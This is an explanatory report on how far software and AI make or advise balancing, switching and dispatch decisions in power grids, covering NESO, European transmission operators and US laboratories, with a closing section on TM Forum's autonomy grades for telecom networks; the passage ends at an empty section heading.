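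Energy UK, a trade body, argues in its *Response to NESO Call for Input on Balancing Settlement and Dispatch* (2026) that self-dispatch is the most effective way to divide risk between NESO and market participants, and that it should be refined rather than replaced. But self-dispatch only determines who makes the first plan. It doesn't explain why a person has to send the corrections, since software could in principle accept bids and offers under the same market rules.

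NESO took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, according to Dyke in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*. That averages about one every 13 seconds, so even with several engineers on shift, there is little time to think about each one.

### The Open Balancing Platform

NESO is moving its balancing work from older systems to the Open Balancing Platform, which it launched in December 2023. The process has several stages, and in June 2026 the work was divided roughly as follows.

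| Stage | How far ahead | Software | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 4 to 24 hours or more | Supplies forecasts and data | Decide which units start and stop, and secure enough spare capacity |
| National dispatch | 4 to 6 hours | Calculates targets every five minutes | Can edit the targets and the demand figure behind them |
| Target dispatch | 30 to 90 minutes | Selects batteries or small units within 60 seconds | Set the requirement, review the selection and can decline units |
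| Fast dispatch | 30 minutes | Selects batteries or small units within 10 seconds | Same as for target dispatch |

National dispatch produces a target for every unit, then adds up the targets by zone. NESO uses zones to share work between desks; one zone might cover the north and another the batteries. In this advisory mode, the engineer at each desk uses the zone's total as a guide when choosing instructions. NESO planned to introduce a new national optimiser in December 2025, but in March 2026 the new optimiser was running in parallel with the old adviser. *Optimisation Stakeholder Focus Group* (Loukarakis, Melchor and Bannister, 2026) still listed it as in testing in late June.

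For batteries and small units, the platform offers bulk dispatch. An engineer enters a requirement, such as 300 MW over the next 39 minutes, and the optimiser finds a low-cost combination of units to meet it. The engineer can decline individual units before the platform sends the remaining instructions together. In one example from NESO, this took seven clicks instead of 600 on the older systems. Bulk dispatch works in approval mode, but an engineer who approves a large batch in a few clicks cannot give each instruction much attention.

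The number of instructions rose sharply after the launch. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the average number per day rose by 1,347% for batteries and 72% for small units, according to NESO's *Skip rates*. The amount of energy instructed rose by 425% for batteries and 31% for small units, so the average battery instruction was for less energy than before. NESO also added engineers, including one at a dedicated battery desk, so software wasn't the only cause.

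Loukarakis and Melchor describe an episode in which the engineer responsible for small units needed five runs of the optimiser and some manual instructions to reach the zone's target. The requirement was about 300 MW in the first run and 650 MW in the last. The optimiser's solutions were within 2%, 3%, 7%, 2% and 0.2% of the lowest possible cost. In the first two runs, engineers declined some of the most expensive units it had selected. The target could also change at any minute as the frequency moved, which partly explains why one run was not enough.

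The optimiser can only use the energy that battery operators declare. Under an older rule, operators may declare only as much power as a battery can sustain for 30 minutes. The operator of a 50 MW battery with 15 MWh left would therefore declare about 30 MW, even if NESO needed 50 MW for 15 minutes. New data fields let operators declare the energy itself, and all operators must use them by 5 November 2026. If the optimiser creates two instructions for a battery, the platform sends only the first, then blocks further instructions in that direction, including those from engineers, until the operator updates the battery's figures.

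Since October 2025, engineers have had another way to send instructions in bulk. They choose the units themselves from a list ordered by price, and the platform creates and sends the instructions. Engineers can also instruct wind farms through the platform, individually or in bulk.

If the software is unavailable, people take over the work. During planned outages of the older systems, engineers gave instructions by telephone, which is impractical for large numbers of small units. NESO estimated that each two-hour outage cost £700,000. In November 2025 it moved the platform to several data centres to remove the need for planned outages.

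### Who sets the limit

On 19 October 2025, NESO expected about 19 GW of wind generation, more than the network could carry out of the windiest areas. Engineers held back 3 to 4 GW of wind for most of the day and bought 2 to 3 GW of replacement energy elsewhere. This is the two-plant example on a national scale, with several constraints affecting each other. NESO typically monitors 30 to 40 such constraints, and up to ten are active at once.

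The platform's first method of handling constraints blocked all the spare output of any unit behind an active constraint, even when the line still had some room. The current version, which updates every five minutes, blocks only the output that would exceed the limit, starting with the most expensive units. Suppose three batteries behind a line can each add 60 MW, and the line has room for 100 MW. The first method would have blocked all 180 MW. The current one blocks 80 MW, leaving 60 MW from the cheapest battery and 40 MW from the next cheapest.

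NESO's next step is to let the optimiser choose which units should relieve a constraint. An engineer will set the requirement against the constraint's limit and select the units involved. The optimiser will account for prices and technical characteristics over time and return a solution that the engineer can send with one click. In June 2025, NESO planned to introduce this between July and October that year. It later moved the date to between January and April 2026 to allow more testing, and then to between April and June after more work on the national optimiser. On 23 June, Loukarakis and colleagues still described it as planned.

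Under this arrangement, the engineer sets the limits of the problem and approves the result, while the software makes the choices in between. NESO may also automate part of the limit-setting. In March 2027 it plans to connect the platform to a network-management system that identifies constraints in real time, so that limits can adjust faster to changing conditions. If engineers accept the calculated limits without revising them, the caution in the two-plant example will come from a network model rather than a person, unless the company requires someone to confirm each change.

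### Volta and the Grand Optimiser

Volta is NESO's innovation programme for bringing machine learning into the control room. Woodhouse (2026) describes its aim as a new system for optimising dispatch, with tools that support operators' decisions. Ahmadi's *Volta programme* presents a design in which learned models supply forecasts and other inputs, and a series of optimisers plans energy, reserves and network use together. The system would account for several ways the day might develop instead of assuming a single forecast.

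NESO is working on the central part, the Grand Optimiser, with Tapestry, an energy project at Alphabet's innovation lab X. According to NESO's *The Volta programme*, this work is to produce an overall design, a plan for connecting the Grand Optimiser to NESO's other systems, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the interface. The Grand Optimiser doesn't yet dispatch anything, and these deliverables won't advise engineers on shift or send instructions to power plants.

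NESO mostly describes the finished system as a tool for advising engineers, but Ahmadi's presentation lists "enhanced or automated operator decision support" among the goals. That could mean the software will generate advice automatically or make the decisions itself. The roadmap includes a period of shadowing in the control room, which would let engineers compare the software's output with their own decisions before relying on it.

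Another Volta project, the Advanced Scheduling Adviser, could affect the earlier decision of which power stations to start or stop. NESO's engineers currently make that decision by hand, and the national optimiser uses their choices as fixed inputs. NESO planned to complete a proof of concept in March 2026 and to use the lessons in a scheduling optimiser in June 2027. If a station needs hours to start and is not already running, later stages of dispatch cannot use it, so advice at this point may matter more than advice about the next half hour.

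### What the skip rate measures

In Great Britain, the nearest public measure of how often engineers depart from the cheapest option is the skip rate. A skip occurs when NESO uses a more expensive unit although a cheaper one appeared able to do the same job. The version on NESO's public dashboard covers actions taken to balance supply and demand, and gives the skipped energy as a share of the total. It excludes actions taken to manage the network, as well as energy that the control room could not have used in time.

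NESO's overall skip rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December, according to figures published by Dyke, its director of system operations. Modo Energy's *NESO Dispatch Transparency Event* (2026) puts the average for the year at 39%, so December was well below average. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* gives average battery skip rates of 49% in the first half of 2025 and 38% in the first half of 2026. Comparing the same months of each year removes some of the seasonal effect. The battery figures come from the trade press, but anyone can check them against the half-hourly skip rates by technology that NESO publishes.

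NESO attributes the fall to many small improvements. During 2025 it was also preparing to change how it measures the rate, by excluding units held ready for frequency response, which engineers may pass over on purpose to keep their capacity free. Any such exclusion would lower the rate without changing any instructions, so dispatch may have improved less than the rate fell.

The optimiser causes many skips itself, without an engineer overriding it. In the first of the five runs that Loukarakis and Melchor describe, it left out a unit priced at £132.90 per MWh and selected others at £138.20 and above, because the cheaper unit had to run for longer than the planning period. In other cases, it omitted cheap units because its solution was slightly more expensive than the best possible one.

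The measurement can also make a correct optimisation look like a skip, because NESO's method assesses each five-minute period separately, while the optimiser minimises cost over a longer one. Suppose NESO needs 50 MW for ten minutes. One unit charges £100 per MWh but must run for at least 30 minutes, so it would cost £2,500. Another charges £120 per MWh and can stop after ten minutes, so it would cost £1,000. Choosing the second unit saves £1,500, but looks like a skip on price alone. NESO excludes units with minimum run times of 31 minutes or more, so this rule would not exclude the first unit.

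Zones also cause skips, because a desk that needs 100 MW from its own zone may use a more expensive unit there while a cheaper one is available in another zone. NESO's *Answers to your questions* also lists rejected instructions and managing operational risk among the reasons for skips. Of these reasons, only managing operational risk clearly involves an engineer's judgement.

Engineers skip some batteries deliberately to save money. A battery's operator may plan to export power in an area that already has too much generation, and NESO may pay the operator to stop. The battery still holds the energy, so the operator tries to export it again in the next half hour, and NESO has to pay again. Engineers sometimes reduce a generator instead, because that costs less over the whole day, even though the battery's price is lower at that moment. NESO records this as a skip. It plans to consult from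 29 October 2026 on options that include always reducing generation first, or limiting how many times a battery can charge and discharge during a constraint. Either rule would leave less of this decision to the engineer on shift.

NESO is also using machine learning to study its engineers' decisions, because asking them about each instruction would be impractical. In a project on dispatch transparency, NESO set out to predict how many instructions the engineers issue and for how much energy, then examine which factors most affect the predictions. The researchers found decision-tree models and general-purpose forecasting models promising, but judged language models unsuitable for this kind of data for now. The method may reveal patterns, such as more skips when the wind forecast is wrong, but a factor that helps predict an instruction is not necessarily the reason the engineer sent it.

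The skip rate is also a poor guide to cost. A megawatt-hour bought for 10 pence more than the cheapest alternative counts as much as one bought for £50 more, and NESO is still developing a measure of what skips cost. Total balancing costs rose from £2.5 billion to £2.99 billion in 2025 while the skip rate was falling. NESO attributes around 60% of the total to thermal constraints, which are limits on how much electricity the lines can carry.

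Here, an engineer's decision can also raise costs without being counted as a skip. In the two-plant example, lowering the line limit from 200 to 180 MW means buying 20 MW from plant B at $50 instead of from plant A at $20. This adds $600 an hour, but it isn't a skip because plant A's unused 20 MW is now behind a full line, and NESO's method excludes energy that would make an active constraint worse. In March, NESO (2026) agreed a separate method with the industry for measuring skips behind constraints. It compares the units engineers used to relieve a constraint with the cheapest ones available, but doesn't assess whether the limit itself was too cautious.

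## AI pilots in transmission control rooms

Transmission operators can reroute power by opening lines or rearranging connections inside substations, without changing dispatch. Laboratories and grid companies are testing AI that recommends such changes, analyzes possible equipment failures or sorts alarms. In the pilots described below, the software provides information or advice, and people still operate the switches.

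### Alarm triage and language-model assistants

SCADA raises an alarm whenever a reading crosses a set limit, so one failed line can trigger dozens of alarms about the flows and voltages around it. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) estimate that transmission operators can face more than 100,000 alarms a day, or more than one per second, in an emergency like the Texas winter storm of 2021, compared with about 1,000 on an average day.

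Alarm triage means grouping the alarms that probably share a cause and showing the urgent ones first. Utilities have asked software vendors for this for over a decade, with little progress. Choi and colleagues propose using generative AI for triage and for linking alarms to possible actions. A fair test would count the urgent alarms that the software ranked too low, because leaving out an important alarm is worse than cluttering the screen.

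The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) is developing eGridGPT, a language-model assistant that works in advisory mode to support control-room operators' decisions. An operator might ask whether the grid would remain stable after a certain failure. The assistant writes a short program that fetches the grid data and runs the stability software. If the result shows cascading outages, it writes another program to test a change in generation or switching. A digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, then checks the proposed remedy. NREL's digital twin runs on commercial control-room software and can replay years of data from the western North American grid.

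Cybersecurity rules restrict where such an assistant can run. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide presentation by the laboratory, since renamed NLR, says that NERC's rules currently allow no cloud service. NLR therefore wants a model that runs on the utility's premises, or even on a laptop.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), another US government laboratory, began working with Amazon Web Services in 2026 on tools to help the grid handle severe weather, rising demand and attacks. According to AZoM, a science news site, they will test the tools on a partly cloud-based system in PNNL's operations centre. If NLR is right about the rules, a utility could not simply copy that arrangement in its control room. The tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of physics, which should reduce the errors that language models make. One possible use is deciding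 which lines to shut off during a wildfire, though these tools, too, are meant to be advisory.

PNNL researcher Todd Hay justifies the work partly on the grounds that data centres' demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. That is a good reason for automatic control but a weak one for an AI that advises operators, because the change is over before anyone can read the advice. Such an AI could still help operators prepare, for example by warning them that too little reserve is available.

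US system operators already use more modest tools. In August 2025, ERCOT listed two current uses of machine learning. One tool forecasts battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, the other detects anomalies in market prices, and neither operates a switch. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes three deployments as moving from pilot to production, but OATI sells such software, so its account is weak evidence that operators rely on these systems during a shift.

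Research on language-model agents, which plan and run a series of calculations themselves, has mostly used small grids. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026) reports that the largest grids in the literature have about 100 to 200 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. NREL's model of the western grid has 15,973 buses. The paper therefore sets out a 480-run test on grids of four sizes, from 100 to 100,000 buses. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes agents for transmission operators' grid studies and recommends requiring explicit human validation for critical actions. This would be approval mode if the agent then executed the action. The paper proposes ways to measure the agents' performance but leaves the experiments for later.

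### How opening a line can relieve an overload

Electricity divides among all available routes, with more flowing along those with lower impedance, or opposition to the current. Suppose plant A sends 300 MW to customers at C. One line runs directly from A to C, and another route goes through substation B. All three lines are identical, so the route through B has twice the impedance of the direct line. The direct line therefore carries 200 MW and the route through B carries 100 MW. If the line from B to C has a limit of 80 MW, it is overloaded by 20 MW.

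Engineers could relieve the overload by redispatch, which means changing the plants' planned output. Only a third of A's power flows through B, so they would have to cut A by 60 MW to take 20 MW off the overloaded line, then buy 60 MW from a plant at C. At the prices in the earlier two-plant example, $20 and $50 per MWh, this would cost $1,800 an hour. They could instead open the line from A to B. All 300 MW would then take the direct line, which can carry 350 MW, and the overload would disappear at almost no cost.

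The drawback is that a fault on the direct line would now cut off plant A completely. Transmission operators normally apply the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any single element. This small network would fail the rule even with the switched line closed, because losing the direct line would then push 300 MW through a line limited to 80 MW. Real grids have many more routes, and a switching plan has to leave enough of them in service.

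Splitting a substation can also relieve an overloaded line. Lines in a substation connect to large conductors called busbars, which are joined by a switch called a coupler. Suppose lines 1 and 2 bring in 200 MW and 100 MW. Line 3 carries away 180 MW, above its limit of 150 MW, and line 4 carries away 120 MW, below its limit of 220 MW. Operators could connect lines 2 and 3 to one busbar and lines 1 and 4 to the other, then open the coupler. If the incoming flows stayed the same, line 3 would carry 100 MW and line 4 would carry 200 MW, both within their limits. In practice the incoming flows would change too, so engineers have to recalculate flows across the whole grid.

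### Too many options to check by hand

A substation with *n* connected lines, generators and loads has up to $2^{n-1}$ possible arrangements on two busbars. Ten connections give 512 arrangements, while 24 give more than 8 million. Because the choices at different substations multiply, three ten-connection substations together have about 134 million arrangements, and testing each one against 500 possible failures would take 67 billion calculations.

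Reinforcement learning does most of the search for good actions in advance, during training on a simulated grid. A program called an agent receives the grid's generation, demand and line flows and chooses an action, such as moving a line to another busbar. The simulator calculates the new flows and returns a reward, for example for keeping every line within its limit. Over many simulated days, the agent learns which actions tend to earn the most reward, including those that only help an hour later. Once trained, it can propose an action almost immediately. It works best when the grid resembles the situations it was trained on.

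The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions tested such agents on simulated grids. An agent had to keep the grid running step by step, and its run ended early if the grid collapsed. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, with no expertise in power systems, won the contest held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The organisers concluded that its agent could find flexibility in the grid beyond what people know how to use. But the agents only had to keep the grid safe and did not try to continuously minimise energy losses.

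The organisers wanted assistants for operators rather than a fully autonomous grid. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes the next competition, in which agents could warn a human when their confidence was low. This is a form of handback, and it only works if the warning comes early enough for the operator to study the situation.

A later test shows that a good average can mislead. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) measured how random disturbances affected an agent on a 14-bus grid. At one setting, the agent still survived about 95% as long as it did without disturbances. In the paper's illustration, a grid that would have run for 1,000 steps fails completely after 950, which an operator would call a blackout.

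### Switching trials with European operators

Germany's operators spent €2.9 billion on managing congestion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026). The paper describes software that recommends switching plans but does not operate switches. Planners at two European transmission operators are evaluating it. They currently find switching plans by hand, using experience and power-flow studies.

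The software uses a genetic algorithm instead of reinforcement learning. It makes random changes to the grid's layout, calculates their effect, keeps the better plans and changes those again. It scores each plan partly by the overload it leaves:

$$\lambda_o = \sum_e \max\left(f_e^{\max} - \bar{f}_e,\ 0\right)$$

Here $f_e^{\max}$ is the highest flow on line *e* after any of the failures considered, and $\bar{f}_e$ is the line's limit. The software keeps good plans with different amounts of switching, so planners can compare a plan that splits one substation, for example, with a more effective plan that splits three. Graphics processors let the software evaluate tens of thousands of layouts per second. At 20,000 per second, ten minutes would cover 12 million layouts, less than a tenth of the combinations in the three-substation example.

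This speed depends on a simplified power-flow calculation that leaves out voltage, so the software checks some of the best plans with a full alternating-current calculation before showing them to planners. It does not check short-circuit currents or whether the grid would remain stable in the seconds after a fault, because those calculations take too long. Planners have to run those checks themselves if they think a plan needs them.

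German planners typically have about 45 minutes to choose switching actions, and Belgian planners aim to finish in under 30. The software takes less than 15, which leaves roughly 30 minutes for review in Germany and 15 in Belgium. Faster software would give people more time to check its plans.

Choosing the switching plan before the redispatch can also miss the cheapest solution. Suppose one plan leaves a 10 MW overload that requires 60 MW of redispatch, while another leaves a 20 MW overload that a nearby plant can relieve with 20 MW. The first plan has the better overload score, but its redispatch costs three times as much if replacement power costs the same per MW in both cases.

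Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke (2026), in *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization*, avoid this problem by choosing switching and redispatch together. They worked with all four German transmission operators in a research project from 2022 to 2025. Their method proposes a plan, tests it against each possible failure, and turns every violation into a constraint on the next proposal. If it finishes, it proves that no cheaper plan exists within its simplified model of the grid. On 130 synthetic grids, with one switching action allowed, it solved the problem in 88% less time on average than a standard version of the technique.

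The researchers presented seven plans for real networks to the operators, and all seven passed a first assessment and a full alternating-current check. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose which plans to present, and passing a first assessment is still far from routine use. The method uses conventional optimisation rather than machine learning, so a pilot of switching recommendations is not always a pilot of AI in the narrower sense.

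Great Britain is further behind. NESO describes its search for switching plans as "wholly manual" and expects high levels of automation to take many years. It plans to start developing the first software modules in early 2028. Its long-term goals include real-time recommendations for engineers, but it lists the risk that no feasible solution will be available.

| Work | Organisation and date | Mode | Can the software move a switch? |
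|---|---|---|---|
| eGridGPT | NREL, 2024 | Advisory, in development | No |
| Tools for severe weather and attacks | PNNL and Amazon Web Services, 2026 | Advisory, laboratory tests | No |
| Forecasting and price-anomaly tools | ERCOT, 2025 | Supply information, in use | No |
| Genetic search for switching plans | Two European operators, 2026 | Advisory, under evaluation | No |
| Joint switching and redispatch | Four German operators, 2022–2025 | Advisory, offline assessment | No |
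| Switching optimisation | NESO, development from 2028 | Manual now, advisory planned | No |

### Controllers that already act alone

Transmission grids have automatic switching outside the protection system. When a particular event occurs, a remedial action scheme carries out a response that engineers planned in advance, without operator approval. For example, it may disconnect a generator when two important lines trip. NREL's 2019 model of the western grid contains 265 of these schemes.

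A remedial action scheme can act quickly because it has little to decide and does not compare millions of layouts, but it cannot help with events its designers did not foresee. According to NESO, no network analysis tool in the industry fully automates the search for switching plans in real time. That claim concerns general-purpose tools and does not rule out controllers for small areas, such as the local zone controllers of the French transmission operator RTE. These controllers have fewer switches and failures to consider because they cover only a small area, which also means they cannot coordinate the whole grid.

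### Manual voltage control in the Iberian blackout

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows what can happen when a manual action is too slow. Voltage tends to rise when transmission lines carry little power. Operators can lower it by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power (power that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work). In Spain, control room staff switched these reactors manually.

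Earlier that day, the grid had gone through oscillations that lowered the voltage, so operators disconnected some reactors. Power Magazine reports that they did this only minutes before the voltage rose. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings. Operators could not connect the rest in time because manual switching required processing time. The briefing gives no figure for that time, but it does show how little was left once generators began to trip:

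| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation trips near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW trips in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The sequence took 24 seconds. Operators also could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine. Even if they could have switched faster, they might not have known how much to connect.

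It is less clear whether automatic reactors would have prevented the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's transmission operator, argues that its reactors worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that generators should have provided. The company has an interest in that explanation, but the expert panel also found that some conventional generators had not absorbed or supplied reactive power as required. Many renewable plants did not respond to voltage at all, because their settings tied their reactive power to their output. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that ineffective voltage control was the key phenomenon, and manual switching was one part of that failure.

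Both countries' automatic load-shedding systems activated that day, but they could not stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. The case therefore supports automatic voltage control, which can use fixed rules and does not need machine learning. It also shows that automatic equipment can respond to the wrong problem.

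### RAND's simulations of wider AI use

An AI tool that works well for one company may still cause trouble when many companies use it. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues studied this at the research organisation RAND in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025). They simulated generators, which choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much demand to serve. Each pursued its own payoff, and all faced a large penalty if supply and demand did not match.

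At each step, the simulation picked one player to reconsider its action. The player chose action *a* with this probability:

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}}$$

Here *u* is the payoff from an action, given the other players' last actions, and a higher *T* makes the best action more likely. Players can still choose poor actions, but usually with low probability. In the main experiment, players with AI could choose any available action, while players without it could choose only actions close to their current one.

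Suppose a generator is producing 100 MW. Its options might range from 90 to 110 MW without AI, and from 0 to 300 MW with it. Without AI, the worst mistake is 10 MW, which other players can easily offset. With AI, the mistake could be 200 MW, too much for the next player to correct if that player can adjust by only 10 MW.

Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of AI use, from one to twelve adopters among both generators and aggregators. With few adopters, total welfare rose and stayed near its maximum. With more adopters, it rose faster, but more runs then fell into a much worse stable state. The players without AI had acted as a buffer because their mistakes were small. The other three advantages assumed for AI users (faster decisions, more reliable communications and a greater tendency to pick the best action) did not produce this decline.

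The result depends heavily on how the model represents AI. A player with AI sees more options but still makes random mistakes. The researchers tested the advantages of AI one at a time and did not show what would happen if it both widened the choice and made mistakes rarer. Players with AI also follow the same rule as every player in the older model that the study adapted. When the researchers ran that older model without distinguishing between players, some runs also fell into the poor state, though the researchers could not fully reproduce the model's original results. The finding may therefore reflect the benefits of restricting choices as much as the dangers of AI. However, when all players were limited to small changes, the runs settled at a lower level of welfare than the runs with few AI users.

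RAND's popular account calls the players "grid operators" and says that those without AI struggled to understand the others' unexpected moves. The working paper models neither this confusion nor a control room with authority over the whole grid. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a central authority able to coordinate several players might recover from the bad state. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and they present its conclusions as suggestions for further research.

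### From advice to action

The number of switching options is a strong reason to have software search them but a weaker reason to let it execute the result, because a planner can compare the best five layouts without examining all 12 million. Automatic execution has a clearer advantage when conditions change faster than people can review new plans. If the wind forecast changes every few minutes, an automatic system could keep adjusting the network, while a planner might have to settle for one layout that works reasonably well all afternoon. Even then, operators may not want constant switching. The model that Donkiewicz and colleagues developed with the German operators limits switching changes and sets minimum times between them.

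A serious objection to giving a learned system control is that an agent trained on ordinary days may choose badly in a situation it has never encountered. Choi and colleagues propose using digital twins to generate extreme events for training, which should help with events that engineers can imagine and simulate. However, the Iberian blackout was the first of its kind in Europe, and a training set assembled before it might well have left it out. Human operators would have been unfamiliar with it too, so the objection does not prove that they would do better than the agent.

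An error in the grid model can affect both the software that proposes an action and the software that checks it. Choi and colleagues mention cases where the data show a switch as open although power is flowing through it. If a digital twin copies that error, it may approve a plan that would overload a real line. Comparing the calculated flows with live measurements can catch some of these errors, and a person can phone the substation to check. An automatic system would need a rule that stops it when the readings disagree, as FLISR software has.

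The energy columnist Knuckey warns that AI could bring random behaviour into systems designed to be predictable. For switching plans, a reasonable reply is that although Westerbeck and colleagues' search is random by design, the power-flow check afterwards is not, and a plan that passes is no worse because a random change produced it. This applies only to what the check covers. If the software skips the stability study to save time, a person or another program has to do it before anyone opens a switch.

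ERCOT notes that engineers may hesitate to trust recommendations from models whose reasoning they cannot follow, especially where reliability is crucial. This is also less of a problem for switching than for many other uses of AI, because an engineer can compare the flows before and after a proposed action and see why it relieves the overload, without knowing how the software found it. It is harder to see why the software rejected the alternatives, so a choice of several plans is more useful than one. Even a good explanation of the power flows does not address the broader objection in *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) that a critical system requires responsibility and accountability, which only humans can reasonably provide today.

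Tapia and colleagues suggest limiting the actions available to AI, and this suggests a possible compromise for switching. Engineers could approve a short list of actions after studying their effects on stability and short-circuit currents, and let software choose among them in real time. The software would be faster than a planner and more flexible than a remedial action scheme. But a list short enough for engineers to study in full would exclude most of the millions of layouts that make automated search attractive.

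## How telecom networks are graded for autonomy

Telecom operators describe their automation on a common scale from TM Forum, an industry association of network operators and suppliers. The scale runs from Level 0, where people do the work, to Level 5, where software does all of it. The grade depends on who performs each of the five steps of a control decision, which TM Forum calls awareness, analysis, decision, execution and intent. Intent is the goal, such as keeping the delay on video calls below a certain limit.

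### Who does what at each level

TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides the work as follows.

| Step | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | People | Shared | Shared | Software | Software | Software |
| Analysis | People | People | Shared | Shared | Software | Software |
| Decision | People | People | People | Shared | Software | Software |
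| Execution | People | Shared | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| Intent | People | People | People | People | Shared | Software |
| Applies to | – | Selected scenarios | Selected scenarios | Selected scenarios | Selected scenarios | All scenarios |

At Level 2, software already carries out repairs, but a person chooses them. At Level 3, people and software share the decision. The software might propose every remedy and wait for approval, or it might fix routine faults alone and refer the rest to staff. Webb and Bushaus (2024), in *Autonomous networks*, describe Level 3 as machines assisting decisions under human oversight, which fits both arrangements. A Level 3 grade therefore does not show whether an operator's staff must approve every remedy.

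At Level 4, software does everything from noticing a problem to fixing it, but only in selected scenarios. A scenario is one kind of operation in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. People still set the objective, and the software works out what each part of the network must do to meet it. iTecSpec's *7.1.2 Generic classification of autonomous network level*, a copy of a mobile-industry standard, also describes Level 4 software as working from a goal that people define.

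Level 5 would cover every scenario, and software would set its own goals. TM Forum illustrates the difference from Level 4 with a conflict between customer experience and carbon emissions. For example, one program might be set to switch off some radio equipment at night to save energy, while another is set to keep it on for faster downloads. Level 4 software may be unable to rank these goals, so a person has to set the priority, whereas Level 5 software would set it without help. TM Forum expects some operators to stop short of Level 5 because they don't want to exclude people completely.

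### Choosing and scoring a scenario

An operator starts by matching its services and networks to eleven processes, including fault management, network changes and complaint handling. This produces a full list of scenarios, more than 100 for China Mobile. The operator then selects some of them based on cost, staffing, security and technical feasibility, so Level 4 scenarios are partly the ones that looked easiest to automate.

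Each scenario has a questionnaire with four options per question, from A for the most automation to D for the least. One sample question, worth 5% of the score, is about how a radio network filters out redundant alarms. The answer is A if the system does it automatically, B if people write the rules that the system applies, C if people use the system to filter the alarms, and D if people filter them manually. According to TM Forum's *GB1059L RAN Network Optimization Questionnaire v1.0.0*, a scoring page then calculates the overall result.

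If the result is a weighted average, the formula is

$$L = \sum_i w_i\,s_i$$

where *w* is the weight of each question and *s* the points for its answer. Suppose A to D are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. An operator that answers A to everything except one question worth 10%, where it answers D, scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. That looks close to Level 4. But if the remaining manual task is choosing the remedy, every fault still waits for a person.

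Software can satisfy the questions about intent without setting its own goals. In TM Forum's *GB1059C IP Network Quality Optimization Questionnaire* (2025), which covers China Mobile, one question worth 10% is whether the system lets users enter goals such as avoiding congestion or guaranteeing bandwidth for an application.

The same equipment can earn different scores in different scenarios. EANTC, an independent test laboratory, gave a system of Huawei routers and management software 4.0 for setting up services, 3.8 for optimisation and 3.6 for fault management, according to the laboratory's *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint*.

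### Self-assessment and external validation

Operators first used the questionnaires to grade themselves. In a 2024 pilot, TM Forum found that the results were not comparable and rewrote the questions on radio and core network faults. Most participants then repeated the exercise. In TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*, Qian Bing, a research and development director at China Telecom, predicts that without external review, every operator would reach Level 4 by 2025.

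TM Forum introduced external validation in June 2025. Operators can now submit their assessments for an independent audit, but only evaluators who have completed TM Forum's training may carry out and submit the assessments, according to TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025). External validation makes it harder for a company to grade itself generously, but the process is still not fully independent of the industry. TM Forum developed the method with operators and with suppliers such as Ericsson and Huawei, whose products benefit from high scores.

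The consultancy Bain, which works with TM Forum on the assessments, reports an average of 2.7 for fault management. Two China Mobile subsidiaries have validated scores of 4.0 for faults in their IP networks, which carry data traffic. Companies with high scores have the most reason to seek validation and publish the result, so the difference does not show that auditors are more generous than operators.

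### NBN Co's agent for atmospheric ducting

NBN Co runs Australia's national broadband network. Its fixed wireless service covers 800,000 homes and businesses, sending data by radio instead of cable. In certain weather, layers of air bend the radio signals and carry them unusually far, an effect called atmospheric ducting that can cause interference and slow connections. Mitchell (2026), in *NBN Co wins TM Forum Level 4 for service assurance*, points out that the interference can appear quickly and over a large area, so an automatic response is more practical than relying on operators alone.

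In June 2026, NBN Co received a validated Level 4 rating for the system it uses to deal with such events. According to Ericsson (2026), which supplied the technology, an AI agent translates a general service goal into tasks, monitors the network and predicts when performance will fall. It works out which services are at risk and isolates the cause, then generates possible fixes, evaluates them and applies one. If necessary, it can switch to another arrangement or undo the change. The system received option A in all eight areas of the assessment, for a score of 4.0.

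Ericsson says that this happens without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". In the notes at the end of its announcement, it says only that no human intervention is required. The first wording is more informative because it allows for cases that go to a person. Telecoms Tech News (2026) suggests asking what counts as non-standard, how often it happens and who is on duty when it does. If the network had 1,000 ducting events a year, staff might have to handle 20 of them or 400, and the score of 4.0 doesn't show which.

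The validation is good evidence that the agent can complete the whole sequence in this scenario. The evidence that customers are better off is weaker, because Ericsson reports a "materially improved experience" but gives no connection speeds or outage times from before and after the change.

### A fault in a Level 4 operations centre

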